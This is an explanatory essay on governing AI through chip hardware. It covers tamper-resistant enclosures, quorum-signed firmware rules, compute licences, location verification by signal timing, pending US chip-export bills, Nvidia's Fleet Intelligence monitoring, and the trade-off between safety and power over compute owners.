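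A chip that its owner cannot alter can be useful to everyone else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares AI today to the used-car trade before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how worn a car was and were reluctant to pay for it. An odometer helps buyers only if the seller cannot wind it back. Similarly, a chip could show that a developer had run the safety tests it promised, but only if the developer could not tamper with it.

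### An open design for rival states

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and a second processor. Everything the AI chip receives or sends would pass through the second processor, which could block it, encrypt it or sign a statement about it. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and blow tiny fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. Sealing in the memory matters because the 2025 attacks on protected servers worked through the connection between processor and memory.

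The second processor's firmware would set the rules, so they could change after the sale. Petrie and colleagues' examples include a cap on the number of operations in a training run, a compulsory safety evaluation during large runs, and a check that a developer had left certain data out of training, which would not require the developer to show anyone the data.

Petrie and colleagues want the whole mechanism to be open source so that rivals such as China and the United States can both rely on it. Buterin makes the same argument about parties who distrust each other, and it has the same problem, which is that a delivered chip may not match its design. Petrie and colleagues suggest random inspections of the supply chain. As with any common design, laboratories could also check a sample of the chips under a microscope, though this would destroy them. But owners could not check the chips they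 use, because an infrared camera would show only the enclosure, and opening the enclosure would ruin the chip.

Under the proposal, the device would report only what its owner had reviewed, and owners could compile its firmware from public source code. To protect owners further, at least *k* of *n* authorised parties would have to sign any rule change. To keep the rules current, chips might also stop working unless they installed an update about every three months.

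Combining a quorum with a deadline can let a minority of key holders stop every chip. Suppose nine governments hold keys and six must sign. Any six can impose a new rule, and any four can block one, because only five would be left to sign. But if those four also refuse to sign routine updates for three months, every chip stops. Requiring eight signatures would make a bad rule harder to impose, but then two governments could stop all the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest, though only as a possibility, letting owners return at any time to permanently approved firmware that only limits how many chips can work together. This option may protect an owner more than the open source code does. The signatures would also have to resist forgery by quantum computers, because anyone who could forge them could rewrite the rules for every chip at once.

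Nobody has yet built such a device to the required standard. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected the research to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be. They were building a demonstration model from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit. IFP proposes a three-year, roughly $30 million open programme to produce a mature prototype, which chip companies would then develop further. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026, so money is not the main obstacle.

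IFP prefers special hardware partly because it considers mathematical proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. Proofs have since become much cheaper, but they can only show that a company ran the model it promised. They cannot stop the company from running something else without a proof.

### Licences for large computations

Under a licensing scheme, a chip would run computations above a certain size only while it held a valid licence, a signed permission that expires. Regulators could then act before a dangerous training run instead of punishing the company afterwards. Petrie and colleagues think this could matter greatly if one violation might do irreversible harm, or leave the violator too powerful to punish.

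Whoever issued the licences could also renew them for one company and let a competitor's lapse. In a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin considered a design without that power as a fallback in case legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. Industrial AI hardware would need signatures every week from three international bodies, and the same signatures would work for every device. The three bodies could keep all the machines running or let them all stop, but could not single out an owner. Buterin wanted the design to make it possible to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. A hospital's data centre would stop along with everyone else's, but the breadth of the shutdown would also discourage the signatories from using it for petty reasons.

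### Checking where chips are

The controls closest to becoming law only establish where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken large numbers there anyway. One way to locate a chip is to send it a random number from a server in a known place and time how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km and cannot be in China.

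*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such a system, backed by physical inspections, would be affordable and would produce useful leads. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET as putting the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a country but often not a building.

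Congress is considering several bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July there was a plan to add it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). His was the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). None of the bills in the table was law by 5 December.

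| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations | Cleared to join the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres | Cleared to join the defence bill |
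| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of machines that make advanced chips | Cleared to join the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate in May |

The last of these passed unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). It is the least troubling for owners because it would require no change to any chip.

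The Chip Security Act could be fairly mild or much stricter, depending on how the Commerce Department applies it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", a term that covers periodic on-site audits as well as software and hardware. Rehman argues that the audits should be unannounced, as nuclear inspections are. Audits need nothing inside the chip, unlike timed messages, which need a chip that holds a key and can reply.

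Chip companies have publicly objected that tracking may not work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) contrasts the industry association's phrase "potentially infeasible" with what Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing from them in writing. The security objection deserves more attention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that compulsory location checks could create new weaknesses in the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, replies that such checks need not enable government surveillance and would let American companies export more. It considers location a small addition because chips already report their temperature and power use. That is plausible for a chip that only signs a short reply.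 A channel that also carried commands to stop would be far more dangerous, because a thief with the key could shut down other people's computers.

Nvidia made the same argument in August 2025, insisting that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That December it announced a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said that customers could choose whether to install the software, and that it could read data from their chips but not change how they ran. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* also called it optional. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join the programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

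On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The company gave no start date. The service already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). In less than a year, Nvidia turned an optional service into a condition of doing business for some customers, without having to redesign a chip.

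CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence instead uses Nvidia's own attestation service to confirm that a chip is genuine, so customers and governments have to trust the seller.

### The safety case and the reply

People who want to keep the most powerful computing in a few observable hands worry about the harm that others might do with it. IFP mentions cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and points out that a dangerous ability is hard to take back once it has spread. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. It is detectable, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. And very few companies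 can make the most advanced chips.

Their opponents answer that whoever holds such controls gains power over everyone who needs the chips. A government that took over the licensing office could deny its critics computing power, and would get a complete list of who had how much. IFP concedes that tight restrictions can "entrench power asymmetries". A quorum of rival states reduces the danger that one of them will abuse the system. But ordinary people hold none of its keys, and nine governments that agree on little else might all want to ban AI models they cannot monitor.

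Many of these critics would rather make defences widely available. Buterin favours technologies such as secure software and early detection of epidemics, which help people protect themselves without giving anyone control over them. In Epoch's experiment with Firefox, an open-weight model built working attacks, which supports both sides. A hospital could use such a model to find flaws in its own systems, but attackers could use the same model and may find the flaws first.

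The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different machines. Rules for a company with millions of AI chips do not restrict a person with one security chip, and may protect that person from the company. Small factories do not yet undermine the safety argument either, since a chip with 1,000 transistors cannot train anything dangerous. The positions would conflict if many independent factories could make advanced AI chips. That would help buyers escape pressure from any one government, but regulators would no longer have a short supply chain to control.

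### Where a threshold would fail

A threshold could turn this difference in scale into a rule. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Everyday uses fall far below that:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Decoding cursor movements from 1,024 electrodes for a year | 6 × 10¹² |
| Running a Baochip-1x for a year, at one operation per tick | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
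| Running an RTX 5090 at full speed for a year | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

A password device or a simple neural decoder could therefore be exempt by a very wide margin, and so could a home computer, for now. But Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model at its release, is already below the European threshold.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will come within reach of one graphics card running for a year after

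*t* = log(10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10²¹)) ÷ log *g*

years. That is almost seven years if the amount falls threefold a year, and just over three if it falls tenfold. Faster cards would shorten both periods. A fixed threshold would by then have stopped covering the ability that worried its authors. If regulators instead lowered the threshold to keep pace, it would reach the gaming card at about the same time, and they would have to put controls into home computers or accept that the ability had spread. The Baochip-1x would still be some 500,000 times below the line. A speech decoder that includes a language model would be less secure, because it runs on the kind of card the new rules would cover.

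A temporary threshold may still be worth having, because several years is enough time to repair a lot of software and prepare for epidemics. Supporters of widespread defence could therefore accept controls on the largest machines, but they would want the controls to expire unless governments renewed them.

Training thresholds have another gap. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so the thresholds don't restrain people who download published weights. Petrie and colleagues list a possible remedy: encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips with the same controls. Home users would lose much more from this than from any limit on the size of a computation, because their machines, though still exempt, could not run any new model under the rule.

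Any exemption should also cover deadlines. A data centre can survive a missed update, but a neural interface that stopped after three months without a signature could leave its user unable to speak.

### Who holds the key

Since a chip that binds its owner can be every bit as open as one that serves its owner, buyers cannot tell them apart by asking whether the design is public. Four other questions are more useful, and they give different answers for devices built from similar parts:

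| Device | Who holds the signing key? | Who can change the rules? | Can the owner refuse an update? | Who may inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan with ownership transfer | The owner, after a transfer | The owner | Yes | Anyone can read the logic, but some foundry blocks are closed |
| OpenTitan with a fixed owner | Whomever the manufacturer installed | The same party | Only if that party's software allows it | The same as above |
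| Petrie and colleagues' proposed device | A quorum of authorised parties | The quorum | Perhaps, by returning to the baseline rules | Anyone can read the design, but opening a device destroys it |
| AI chip under Nvidia's monitoring requirement | Nvidia | Nvidia, and governments that regulate it | Not without breaking Nvidia's terms | Nvidia planned to publish the monitoring software, but the chip is closed |

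The right to refuse an update means little if refusing it stops the chip from working, so buyers should ask what happens after a refusal. A key holder that signs the same public update for everybody also has much less power over a particular customer than one that can sign an update for a single serial number.

The rules a chip enforces on its owner can change after the sale. Customers who chose to install the Fleet Intelligence software in early 2026 had no assurance that it would stay optional. A contractual promise not to change the rules protects the owner only while the company honours it and the law allows it. An owner who holds the only key that can authorise new firmware is better protected, because the maker would need the owner's cooperation to change the rules.
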